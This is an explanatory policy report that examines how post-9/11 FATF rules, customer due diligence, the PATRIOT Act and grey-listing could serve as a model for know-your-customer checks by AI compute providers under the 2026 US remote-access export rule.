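# Post-9/11 rules against terrorist financing as a model for customer checks by AI compute providers

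## What are customer checks, and why propose them for computing power?

Customer due diligence is the set of checks that banks and other financial firms run on the people and companies they serve. A bank finds out who the customer is, who owns or controls the customer and what the account is for, then monitors whether the customer's activity matches the answers. These checks are also called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, especially when the term refers to the initial identity check. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards for the checks and reviews how well countries apply them. Its standards have called for the checks since 1990, at first to counter money laundering and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to counter terrorist financing as well. A newer proposal would extend the checks to companies that rent out computing power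 for artificial intelligence, so that someone knows who is training or running powerful AI systems and for what purpose.

One customer might be a teacher opening an account at a bank in Lyon, and another a start-up that wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, from a data centre elsewhere in Europe.

The bank typically takes the teacher's name, date of birth and address and compares them with a passport or another official document. It asks whether the account is for her or for somebody else, what she will use it for and where the money will come from. If she says she lives on her salary and large cash deposits arrive the following month, the bank has to look into them. If it suspects a crime, it has to tell the authorities. The bank has to run some version of these checks on every new customer.

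The data centre's questions are narrower and come from American export law. The US Commerce Department's export-control office issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 while the office was still collecting comments on it. Under the rule, the chip supplier or the data centre needs a US licence if the data centre provides a large amount of computing power from advanced US-controlled chips to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. TechCrunch estimated this at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*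 (2026), so an order for 1,000 exceeds the threshold.

The data centre therefore has to learn where the start-up's parent company is based, who owns or controls the start-up, and whether it will train or supply models for a company in one of the listed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) advises data centres to go further by getting written statements of what the customer will use the chips for and forbidding resale to restricted companies by contract. Chip suppliers also have reason to press data centres about their customer checks, because if a data centre cannot or will not show how it does them, the supplier must presume that a prohibited use is under way until it has resolved the doubt.

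This licence requirement does not apply if French founders own the start-up and it works only for French clients, whatever they mean to do with the model. The bank has to look for criminals and terrorists of any nationality, whereas the November rule directs the data centre to look for companies from particular countries. The rule would therefore not require the data centre to look for an attacker with a clean passport and a French company, though the bank would have to.

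### The parts of customer due diligence

The full procedure has seven parts, and most of them have at least a rough equivalent for computing power.

Customers must first identify themselves. A person gives a name and personal details, and a company gives its registered name, its legal form and the names of the people who run it. The required information varies by country, and the European Union is trying to set a single list for all its members. AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), a draft from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would specify what firms must collect.

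The firm then checks the customer's information against an independent source, such as a passport or a company register. This shows that the person or company exists, but it is much less effective at catching customers who use someone else's identity or set up a real company as a front.

For that reason the firm also has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The teacher's case is simple unless she is opening the account for somebody else. A company may belong to a second company in another country, which belongs to a trust, and the firm has to follow the chain to a person. Countries have found this the hardest part to make work. In the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), ministers from its member governments conceded that few countries had fully shown that their authorities could get accurate and timely information on owners.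 The FATF has since tightened its standards on the ownership of companies and trusts. Compute customers raise the same problem. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises firms to ask who signs the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is renting on behalf of a restricted company.

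Next the firm learns the purpose of the business, mainly so that it can judge whether the customer's later conduct fits. A cash deposit that would be normal for a restaurant is strange for a teacher. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, gives the similar example of a developer that uses far more computing power than its stated project could need.

The firm then monitors the customer for as long as the relationship lasts. *Recommendation 10*, the FATF's due diligence standard as published by its Caribbean sister body, CFATF, also calls for checks on existing customers, according to how important and risky each relationship is. Monitoring is easier for a bank, because it carries out every payment itself and so sees the amount and the recipient. A data centre sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the chips are calculating. The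 November rule requires a lighter kind of monitoring, for changes in who is using the chips. A data centre that starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if the chips arrived years earlier.

The firm keeps records of all this, mainly so that investigators can reconstruct events afterwards. Records are often more useful after an attack than before it, when nobody knows which of millions of customers to look at. The US rule also relies on records. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers.

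Finally, a firm that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing must send a suspicious transaction report to its country's financial intelligence unit, a public agency that collects and analyses such reports and supports investigators with the results. Warning the customer is an offence known as tipping off, and the law protects staff who report. The Isle of Man GSC's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*, a guide from the island's gambling regulator, describes the unit as central to how a country uses financial intelligence. Computing power has no established equivalent of this unit. According to summaries of the November rule by Katten and the National Law Review, a data centre with a restricted customer must apply for a licence or turn the business away. Neither summary describes a duty to report a customer who behaves alarmingly but whose nationality raises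 no concern.

Firms apply the seven parts more strictly to some customers than to others. Since February 2025 the FATF's standards have required countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. The teacher in Lyon should face simpler checks than a shell company with an owner in a secrecy haven.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 group of large industrial democracies founded the FATF at its 1989 Paris summit to combat money laundering (Austria's Finance Ministry, *Financial Action Task Force*), and the FATF published its first 40 Recommendations a year later. After the 2001 attacks it added eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, and later a ninth. The current set, which the FATF (2012) adopted in February 2012 and last amended in June 2026, again has 40 Recommendations and covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons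 of mass destruction. Recommendation 10 deals with customer due diligence. Others deal with record keeping, suspicious transaction reports, financial intelligence units, the criminal offences themselves and cooperation between countries.

No treaty created the FATF, and lawyers class its standards as soft law, meaning norms that states follow without a binding legal obligation. Its authority rests on a mandate from ministers, who treated it as a temporary forum until they made the mandate open-ended from 2020. Its 40 members decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least three times a year. They commit to implementing the Recommendations fully and to undergoing mutual evaluation, in which assessors from other countries review their laws and results and the FATF publishes the outcome. Because legal systems differ, the Recommendations set out what a country should achieve, and each country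 writes its own law. Nine regional bodies, including the Caribbean one, endorse the same standards and review their own members in the same way. Together with the FATF, they cover more than 200 jurisdictions, which include both states and territories with their own financial laws, such as the Isle of Man.

### Computing power, and who sells it

Compute is the processing power that AI models need, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute providers rent this power out. The best known are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but there are also smaller data-centre operators. Some AI developers buy chips and build their own facilities, but many others rent. Customers who rent use the chips over the internet, which export lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026)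 notes that, until the November rule, the Bureau's published advice was that export controls did not cover such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one copy takes far less compute, and many large models are small enough to run on a single server with about eight chips.

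The standard measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The total depends on how many chips work, how fast and for how long. TPP measures only the chips' maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If 750 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million, each has a TPP of 16,000, which at 16 bits per operation means 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations a second. The start-up's 1,000 chips could then perform 10^18 operations a second and, over 100 days at full speed, about 8.6 × 10^24. Real training runs reach only part of full speed, so the actual total would be lower.

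A threshold based on the rate of computing can miss customers who do a large amount of work over time. A customer who rents 700 chips stays under the US threshold, yet in 143 days those chips can do the same work as 1,000 chips in 100 days. Customers can therefore get round the rule by renting fewer chips for longer. Splitting an order between two sites does not work if the sites pool their work, because the threshold counts linked data centres together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains.

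The case for customer checks by compute providers starts with the great many chips needed to train a very capable model. A developer that does not own them must go to a provider that does. BlueDot Impact argues that checks at that point would give governments a view of risky development and help them enforce other rules, including export controls. It also describes an alternative in which AI companies check the people who use their models, and warns that such checks cost money, exclude some users and link people's identities to conversations that may be very private.

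Checks by AI companies have a gap when a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run on their own or rented hardware. After the download, the developer has no account to suspend and no customer to question. If the user rents the hardware, the compute provider may be the only business left that knows who the user is, but there is no such business if the user owns the hardware.

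### Attacks, and the question they raise

For comparison with September 2001, an AI-enabled attack is a deliberate attack on people or critical systems in which an AI system gave material help. Critical systems are those a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Help is material if the attackers would probably have failed, or done much less damage, without it. An attack in which a group used a model to find a flaw in a water utility's control software and then shut off the supply would meet the definition. A bombing planned by ordinary means would not, even if the attackers asked a chatbot for train times. Accidents are also excluded, however severe.

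The Bureau's stated concern in the November rule is that companies from the listed countries could use rented chips to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A threshold of hundreds of chips makes sense to the Bureau because it is concerned with rival states that have large budgets, but a terrorist group with a downloaded model might need only one server.

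It is unclear whether peer review could spread customer checks among compute providers as it did among banks. In *20 years*, a history of its own work, the FATF credits the further pressure on countries to adopt its Recommendations mainly to multilateral peer review. This is encouraging, but the FATF is describing its own success, so the account needs outside confirmation. Even if correct, it would show only that countries passed the rules, not that the rules stopped anyone. The FATF was also twelve years old at the time of the 2001 attacks and already had 40 Recommendations, which governments could extend to terrorist financing within weeks. Compute providers have an American export rule with a narrower aim, and no international body of their own.

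## What did governments adopt after 11 September 2001, and why so fast?

Within seven weeks of the attacks, governments had adopted the core of today's international rules against terrorist financing. The UN Security Council, the G7 finance ministers, the US Congress and the FATF acted one after another. They required states to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' money, but added little to the checks that banks run on ordinary customers. Those checks came mainly from the FATF's older standards on money laundering, which it did not tighten until 2003.

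### From the Security Council to the FATF

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every UN member to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets.

The G7 finance ministers published an action plan on 6 October (G7, 2001). They pledged that each member would ratify a 1999 UN convention against terrorist financing, and assigned the FATF to work out specific measures. The FATF had already decided to hold an emergency plenary in Washington at the end of the month. The ministers also asked banks to adopt new customer identification guidance from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors.

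On 26 October President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad anti-terrorism law with a long section on money laundering and terrorist financing. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1, according to American Banker's *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation*.

On 29 and 30 October 2001, the FATF's 29 member governments and two member organisations agreed eight Special Recommendations on Terrorist Financing and a timetable for carrying them out. *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (International Information Programs, 2001), a US State Department publication, reprints the press release that sets out the timetable. By 31 December 2001 every member had to assess its own laws against the eight standards, commit to complying by June 2002 and plan how to fill any gaps. By February 2002 the FATF would write guidance for banks on how terrorists raise and move money. In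 June 2002 it would start to identify countries without adequate measures and discuss possible responses, including countermeasures.

The FATF invited all other countries to take part on the same terms. Jimmy Gurulé, the US Treasury under secretary, expected the penalty for failure to resemble the public "name and shame" lists that the FATF already used against money-laundering havens. He said in International Information Programs' *U.S. Applauds FATF Action Against Terrorist Financing* (2001) that the FATF might also impose economic consequences, but gave no details.

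The first deadline led governments to report on their own compliance. At a meeting in Hong Kong on 1 February 2002, attended by almost 60 jurisdictions, the FATF (2002) announced that its members had finished the first phase of these self-assessments, and it asked all other countries to return the same questionnaire by 1 May. The reports showed how widely countries accepted the standards but gave much less evidence of how well they applied them.

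### What Resolution 1373 made binding

When the Security Council "decides" something under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, every UN member must comply. When it "calls upon" states to act, lawyers generally treat this as a recommendation. Resolution 1373 uses both forms, and the IMF's *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, part of a handbook for people drafting national laws, goes through them clause by clause.

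The first two paragraphs of UN Security Council Resolution 1373 are binding. The first requires states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts. They must make it a crime to deliberately provide or collect money for such acts, and they must freeze without delay the funds of people who commit or attempt them, including funds held through companies those people control. They must also forbid anyone on their territory to make money or financial services available to such people. The second paragraph goes beyond financing and requires states to deny terrorists support and safe haven, bring them to justice, help other states' investigations and control borders.

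In the third paragraph the Council called on states to exchange information faster, guard against abuse of asylum and join the anti-terrorism treaties, including the 1999 convention. Joining therefore remained voluntary. But the Council had already put the convention's central offence into a binding paragraph in very similar words, so even a state that had never signed the convention had to make terrorist financing a crime.

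Resolution 1373 was an unusual use of the Council's powers because it laid down general rules on all terrorist financing, whereas the Council had mostly dealt with particular crises and the states involved in them. The IMF handbook describes it as "quasi-legislative". The resolution did not define terrorism or list any names. The Council also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor the results, and the committee took the view that states must freeze the assets of suspects whom other states had identified. This raised difficulties because governments define terrorism differently and often will not share the facts behind their suspicions. Freezing orders still spread quickly. Paul O'Neill, the US Treasury secretary, told the FATF on 29 October that more than 80 countries had them in place.

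The resolution does not explicitly require banks to identify their customers, though a government could infer that duty from the general order to "prevent and suppress" terrorist financing. The IMF's lawyers thought the distinction between binding and voluntary paragraphs might matter little to people drafting laws, since the committee would monitor the whole resolution. No paragraph of either kind deals with wire transfers or charities, both of which the FATF covered a month later.

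### The Special Recommendations

The table lists the eight standards and the ninth, which the FATF added in October 2004. The FATF merged all nine into its 40 Recommendations in 2012, and the last column shows where each now appears.

| Special Recommendation | What countries should do | Place since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| I. UN instruments | Ratify the 1999 convention and carry out the UN resolutions on terrorist financing, particularly Resolution 1373 | 36 |
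| II. Criminal offence | Criminalise the financing of terrorism, terrorist acts and terrorist organisations, and bring the proceeds of these offences under money-laundering law | 5 |
| III. Freezing and confiscation | Freeze terrorists' funds without delay and give the authorities power to seize them | 6 |
| IV. Suspicious transactions | Require banks and other covered businesses to report promptly if they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, a link to terrorism | 20 |
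| V. International cooperation | Give other countries the greatest possible help with investigations, deny suspects a safe haven and extradite them where possible | 37 to 40 |
| VI. Alternative remittance | License or register everyone who transfers money for others, including informal networks, and apply the FATF's rules for banks to them | 14 |
| VII. Wire transfers | Require the sender's name, address and account number to travel with each transfer, and closer scrutiny of transfers that lack them | 16 |
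| VIII. Non-profit organisations | Review the law on organisations that terrorists could exploit, and make sure they cannot misuse charities | 8 |
| IX. Cash couriers (2004) | Detect cash carried across borders, through declarations or disclosure on request, and stop it where officials suspect a link to terrorism or money laundering | 32 |

Gurulé singled out the standards on remittance, wire transfers and charities as new territory. The remittance standard was aimed at networks such as hawala, in which a customer hands cash to a broker in one country and an associate of that broker pays out the same sum in another. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* describes brokers who wrote their records by hand in a private shorthand and usually destroyed them after the payment. Al Qaeda had used such networks heavily in Pakistan, Afghanistan and the United Arab Emirates. (Staff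 of the commission that investigated the attacks wrote the monograph, and the commissioners did not formally approve it.)

Some of the standards are much more precise than others. The one on wire transfers lists three pieces of information that must accompany a payment, so an inspector can check whether a bank includes them. The one on charities calls for countries to review their laws and prevent misuse, but doesn't describe a law that would do so.

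### Where the duty to check customers came from

Judging by their text, the Special Recommendations played a smaller part in spreading customer checks through the world's banks than people often think. The standard on wire transfers covers the sender of a payment, not everything a bank should know about an account holder. The reporting standard depends on banks already knowing enough about their customers to notice something suspicious. The remittance standard does extend customer checks, but only by applying the FATF's existing rules for banks to money-transfer businesses.

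Those rules were in the FATF's Forty Recommendations on money laundering, and the Special Recommendations open by explaining that the two sets work together. The drafters of the 1999 convention also borrowed from the Forty. Under Article 18, member states must require financial institutions to use "the most efficient measures available" to identify customers, and to report suspicious transactions. States need only consider adopting the more detailed measures, which include refusing accounts whose owners can't be identified, verifying that a corporate customer legally exists, and keeping transaction records for at least five years. *Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (Forget 2002), a paper by a consulting lawyer at the IMF, attributes this weaker wording to the measures' origin in FATF recommendations.

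The FATF tightened the Forty Recommendations in June 2003, in a revision it had planned before the attacks. At the October 2001 plenary it agreed to take terrorist financing into account in the revision and to look more closely at beneficial owners, company structures and correspondent banking, where one bank makes payments for a bank in another country. It arranged an extra plenary in Rome in May 2002 to speed up the work. The 2003 text grouped the separate checks under the name customer due diligence. It called for these checks whenever a bank suspected terrorist financing, whatever the sum, and extended them to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and other businesses outside finance.

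The two sets of standards remained separate until February 2012. By then, the FATF wanted to judge how well countries used their laws as well as whether they had passed them, as its executive secretary told the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee in *Tackling terrorism financing* (McDonell 2012).

In the United States, section 326 of the PATRIOT Act requires financial institutions to have effective measures for verifying who their customers are. The Treasury did not issue detailed rules on what information to collect and how to verify it until May 2003, about a year and a half after Congress passed the Act. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's staff monograph, gives two reasons for section 326. Identity checks might deter terrorists from using banks, and they would leave a trail for investigators. The second reason fits the 2001 plot better,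 because the hijackers had opened their US accounts in their real names.

### Why governments could move in weeks

Governments moved quickly partly because the FATF already had 12 years of experience in persuading countries to change their laws, as well as public lists of those that refused. When O'Neill opened the emergency plenary, he said that the FATF had convinced other nations to pass laws against money laundering "without the force of law or treaty" (International Information Programs, *Treasury's O'Neill Urges Global Money Laundering Standards*, 2001), and he asked it to do the same for terrorist financing. Governments also believed that the FATF's tools would work against terrorist financing because, according to McDonell, they reasoned that terrorists and other criminals generally move money by the same methods. In October 2001 this reasoning allowed the FATF to start work without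 a new organisation or theory, though the 9/11 Commission's staff later disputed it because terrorists typically move small sums that look ordinary.

Extending the FATF's existing standards took little drafting. Banks in many countries already had to report suspected money laundering, so a duty to report suspected terrorist financing required a few lines of text and no new reporting system. A single sentence in the remittance standard applied all of the FATF's rules for banks to remittance businesses.

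Diplomats had also finished the UN convention before the attacks. The foreign ministers of the G8 (the G7 countries and Russia) made preventing terrorist fund-raising a priority in May 1998, France proposed a text that autumn, and the General Assembly adopted it on 9 December 1999. Only a handful of states had ratified the convention by September 2001, and it was not yet in force. States joined faster after the attacks. The convention took effect on 10 April 2002 among 31 states, and by the end of April 2003 it was in force among 80, according to the IMF.

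The Security Council had already ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban in 1999 and of Osama bin Laden in 2000. Another resolution from 1999 contained some elements of Resolution 1373, but it was not binding because the Council had not adopted it under Chapter VII. In September 2001 the Council could draw on that resolution and on the convention to write binding rules.

Congress already had several drafts from earlier attempts. *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's staff monograph, describes a Treasury-backed bill of 2000 to control foreign banks' accounts in the United States. The bill had wide support from both parties in the House but failed in the Senate Banking Committee, whose chair opposed more regulation of banks. Similar bills were pending in 2001. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy,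 2001), a briefing for Congress updated 11 days before the attacks, describes one that would have let the Treasury impose special measures on foreign jurisdictions of "primary money laundering concern". Another would have banned US accounts for offshore shell banks and required closer checks on wealthy foreigners' accounts. All three measures went into the PATRIOT Act, as sections 311, 313 and 312.

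Rules for money-transfer businesses had been pending since 1994, when Congress told the Treasury to regulate them. The Treasury issued a final rule in 1999, to take effect on 31 December 2001, but in the summer of 2001 it announced a delay of six months for registration and nine months for reporting suspicious activity. After the attacks it went back to the original date. The United Arab Emirates, through which most of the hijackers' money had passed, had begun drafting a money-laundering law in 1999 at American urging, and it also finished the law only after the attacks.

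Governments could write so much so quickly because they had these drafts to work from. Most of the drafts had been available for years, but banks, legislators or lack of interest had held them back until the attacks removed much of that resistance. Nobody can know what governments would have agreed in seven weeks without drafts, but the least developed part of the package gives some indication. On charities, where neither the convention nor Resolution 1373 offered a model, the FATF agreed an aim and left each country to work out how to achieve it.

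### The customer checks that Americans rejected in 1999

The best-known of the earlier American drafts would have made customer checks compulsory. In 1998 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Treasury to issue know-your-customer rules. The bill did not become law, but on 7 December 1998 the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions proposed such rules under their existing powers.

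The Federal Reserve's version (1998) would have required each bank to have a written programme by 1 April 2000. The bank would have had to establish who its customers were, including the people behind a company or trust, and where the customers' money came from. It would also have had to work out what transactions to expect from each customer, watch for departures from that pattern and report anything suspicious. Low-risk customers could be checked more lightly. The Federal Reserve argued that many banks already did this informally, but that some had trouble persuading customers to answer questions that other banks did not ask. A rule for all banks, it argued, would remove that problem.

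The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, received 254,394 public comments, of which only 105 were in favour, according to its *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve (1999) received more than 17,000 comments, and the OCC (1999), which supervises national banks, received more than 16,000. Nearly all of those comments were also opposed.

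Most commenters were private citizens who saw the rule as an invasion of their privacy. Some also argued that it would fail to stop money laundering and that banks would pass the cost on to customers. The banks objected to the expense, especially for small institutions, and feared losing customers to financial firms that the rule did not cover. Both groups questioned whether the FDIC had the authority to issue the rule. The agencies withdrew the proposal on 23 March 1999. Congress also considered weakening the controls already in force, and the 9/11 Commission's staff found that the episode made Treasury regulators hesitate over later rules.

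After the attacks, Congress adopted a narrower check for most customers than the one in the rejected proposal. Section 326 of the PATRIOT Act requires a bank to verify who a customer is, but not to ask where the customer's money comes from or to build a profile of expected transactions. For most people this was much less intrusive than the proposal, since many were used to showing identification when they opened an account. The Act's heavier checks fell on foreign banks and wealthy foreign clients, who had little influence over American legislators. The Act also dealt with two of the objections raised in 1999, because Congress itself had now authorised the rules and they covered brokers and other financial firms as well as banks.

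Part of the rejected 1998 proposal was in effect already law. Murphy notes that since April 1996 banks had had to report transactions of a kind the customer would not normally make. A bank could hardly do that without some idea of what was normal for that customer. By 2004 the 9/11 Commission's staff assumed that the reporting duty required a bank to know an account's beneficial owner, its likely transactions and the general source of its money. The 1998 proposal would have made that expectation a formal rule and had examiners test each bank against it.

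Rules on beneficial ownership took much longer. ACAMS's *Counterterrorist financing still a work in progress 20 years after 9/11*, from an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, describes nearly 15 years of American efforts to stop criminals from hiding behind companies. These efforts led to a December 2020 law that required the Treasury to build a database of beneficial owners and revise its customer due diligence rule.

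## How do peer review and grey-listing make countries pass the rules?

The FATF can have officials from other governments examine a country's laws and results, publish what they find and, if serious weaknesses persist, add the country to a public list. It cannot fine the country or take it to court. Banks and investors elsewhere consult the list, and some respond by asking more questions, charging more or leaving. There is reasonable evidence that listed countries change their laws faster. How much money they lose is much less certain. Estimates range from a fall in capital inflows equal to 7.6% of GDP to no consistent effect.

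### Who examines a country, and when

A mutual evaluation takes about a year and a half from the first agreed timetable to the final debate. The FATF (2024) sets out each stage in its procedures, which it amended again in June 2026.

The assessment team usually has five or six experts, including at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. Most come from the governments of FATF members, and FATF staff support them. Three more experts, from countries other than the assessors', check the drafts for quality and for consistency with earlier reports, but they cannot change the text. Every member must supply its share of these experts. A member that has supplied too few by June 2031, when the current round is due to end, will have to pay for the shortfall.

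The country has to show that its laws meet the standards and that they work. At least seven months before the assessors arrive, it sends in its laws and an account of how criminals and terrorists might use its financial system. Meanwhile, the FATF invites other governments to describe how well the country has cooperated with them on investigations. Before the visit, the assessors review the laws and mark each requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met, and the country can respond to two drafts of this analysis.

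Only laws in force by the end of the assessors' visit count towards the ratings. The assessors may mention a bill still before parliament, but they give no credit for it. A finance ministry whose bill has stalled can therefore tell legislators the date by which it must be in force to improve the country's rating.

The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. The assessors question ministries, police, supervisors and the financial intelligence unit, and also meet banks and other private firms. They can ask to see the firms without officials present, which matters because a bank may be reluctant to criticise its supervisor in front of the government. Before they leave, they give the country a written summary of their preliminary findings.

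At least 29 weeks then pass before the debate. The country has four weeks to comment on a first full draft and can comment again on a second. The two sides meet to settle what they can, and six weeks before the plenary the FATF circulates the draft to all delegations, which have two weeks to comment. Two weeks before the plenary, the chairs of the FATF's evaluations group send out a short list of key issues, usually five and no more than seven. The plenary spends three or four hours on these issues and on the country's list of priority reforms.

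The plenary can order changes to the report only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade the other delegations as well as the assessors. Once adopted, the report belongs to the FATF, not just the assessors. The FATF typically publishes it a few months after the debate, following a final consistency check.

### Grades for laws and grades for results

Assessors give 51 grades. Forty are for laws and institutions, one for each Recommendation, and 11 are for results, which the FATF calls Immediate Outcomes. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide from a compliance training company, sets out both scales.

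| Laws: one grade for each of 40 Recommendations | Results: one grade for each of 11 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

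Assessors grade customer checks both in law and in practice. For Recommendation 10, they look at whether the country's statutes require banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners. One of the outcomes covers whether banks and other firms apply such measures in proportion to the risk and report suspicious transactions. A country could copy a model law word for word and be compliant on Recommendation 10, but it would get a low outcome grade if its banks still opened accounts for shell companies without asking who owns them.

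Grades for results are harder to give consistently, because assessors have to weigh statistics, case files and interviews instead of comparing one text with another. They are also much harder for poor countries to raise. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A legislature can pass a law in a few weeks, but training supervisors and prosecutors takes years, so passing the laws doesn't show that a country applies them.

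### Follow-up, and the round now under way

After adoption, the country goes onto one of three tracks. A country with good grades reports on its own progress after three years. A country that needs major improvements also reports after three years, but experts from other members analyse its claims. A country with fundamental weaknesses may go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF panel that prepares the public lists.

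A country can ask for better grades on its laws once it has changed them. On every track, only measures in force by the reporting deadline count, with an exception for enacted laws about to take effect.

The FATF's current round of evaluations, its fifth, began in 2024. According to the FATF (2022), it runs on a six-year cycle, shorter than the last, and countries have three years after an evaluation to fix the weaknesses it found. Countries that do not fix them face further measures automatically, which can include a public statement of concern. Each country also receives a roadmap of priority actions, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. The FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister in a letter, and the FATF sends the country's delegation a copy of that letter every year until follow-up ends. Assessors also concentrate on laws that have changed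 since the previous evaluation, which leaves more time to assess results.

The FATF (2025) adopted the first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. The FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore at its Mexico City plenary in February 2026. Reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June, and on Mexico and the United States in October. None of these nine countries has reached the three-year deadline, so it is too early to judge whether the deadline works.

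### The regional bodies

The nine regional bodies evaluate countries that are not FATF members. GIABA, for example, covers West Africa and belongs to the regional bloc ECOWAS. ESAAMLG covers eastern and southern Africa, and MONEYVAL, a committee of the Council of Europe, covers European states outside the FATF.

These bodies follow the FATF's lead closely. After the FATF rewrote its procedures and standards in 2022, ESAAMLG (2025) revised its own to match before starting a new round, and GIABA (2026) has issued revised procedures for its next one. MONEYVAL completed visits to Serbia, Slovenia and Armenia in 2025 and planned to send teams to Albania and Czechia in the spring of 2026. Some countries belong to both the FATF and a regional body and undergo a joint evaluation, as Canada did with the Asia/Pacific Group. In such cases, the FATF normally supplies three of the assessors and the regional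 body one or two. Under the procedures, the FATF's view of the report is presumed final.

Listing is even more centralised. Experts from regional bodies sit on the groups that examine listed countries, and each group has one chair from the FATF and one from the region, but the FATF's own plenary makes the decision. A government in West Africa or the Pacific can therefore be listed without having a vote on the decision, under standards it did not write. The FATF has taken some steps to answer this complaint. In June 2026 it held the first meeting of a consultative group with the chairs of the regional bodies, and Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the plenary as guests under their own flags, but neither step gave them a vote (FATF, 2026).

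### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

The name-and-shame lists that Gurulé had in mind in October 2001 came from the FATF's campaign against what it called non-cooperative countries and territories. In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying them, such as excessive bank secrecy and a refusal to help foreign investigators. In June 2000 it listed 15 places, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001, for a total of 23.

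When the FATF listed a country, it called on banks everywhere to give special attention to business with that country. If the country still did not act, the FATF could ask its members to take countermeasures, as it did against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. All 23 listed countries eventually changed their laws to the FATF's satisfaction. Russia left the list in October 2002 and joined the FATF the following June. Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

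The campaign eventually got laws passed in every country it targeted, though this took more than six years. Its method had a serious weakness, because the FATF was judging mostly non-member countries without their agreement and by criteria that it had not applied to its members in the same way. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank disliked the approach, and in 2002 the FATF agreed not to review further countries while the two institutions ran a trial of assessments against the FATF's standards.

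The FATF resumed listing countries after the financial crisis. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked it to publish a list of high-risk countries by February 2010, and it met the deadline. The new system linked listing to mutual evaluation, so that members and non-members faced the same tests.

### How a country gets onto today's lists, and off them

The grey list is formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". A country on it has agreed with the FATF on an action plan and deadlines. The black list covers "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". The FATF asks all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to them, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures.

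According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, a country qualifies for review if, in its evaluation, 20 or more of the 40 grades for its laws fall in the two lower categories, or if it gets weak grades on three of six key Recommendations. It also qualifies if it gets low grades for results on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate grades on nine, with at least two of them low.

The six key Recommendations cover the offence of money laundering, the offence of terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer due diligence, record keeping and suspicious transaction reports. The last three govern how banks deal with their customers. A country that neglected only those three would still qualify for the review that can lead to grey-listing, even if its other laws were good.

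Before listing a country with a poor score, the FATF now also applies a priority threshold, which is meant to direct listing at countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system and to spare those with little capacity. A country in active review has a year to make progress on its priority actions, and the FATF lists it publicly if it doesn't make enough. The deadline gives governments a strong reason to act early. It also complicates research on listing, because some countries change their laws to avoid the list and never appear on it.

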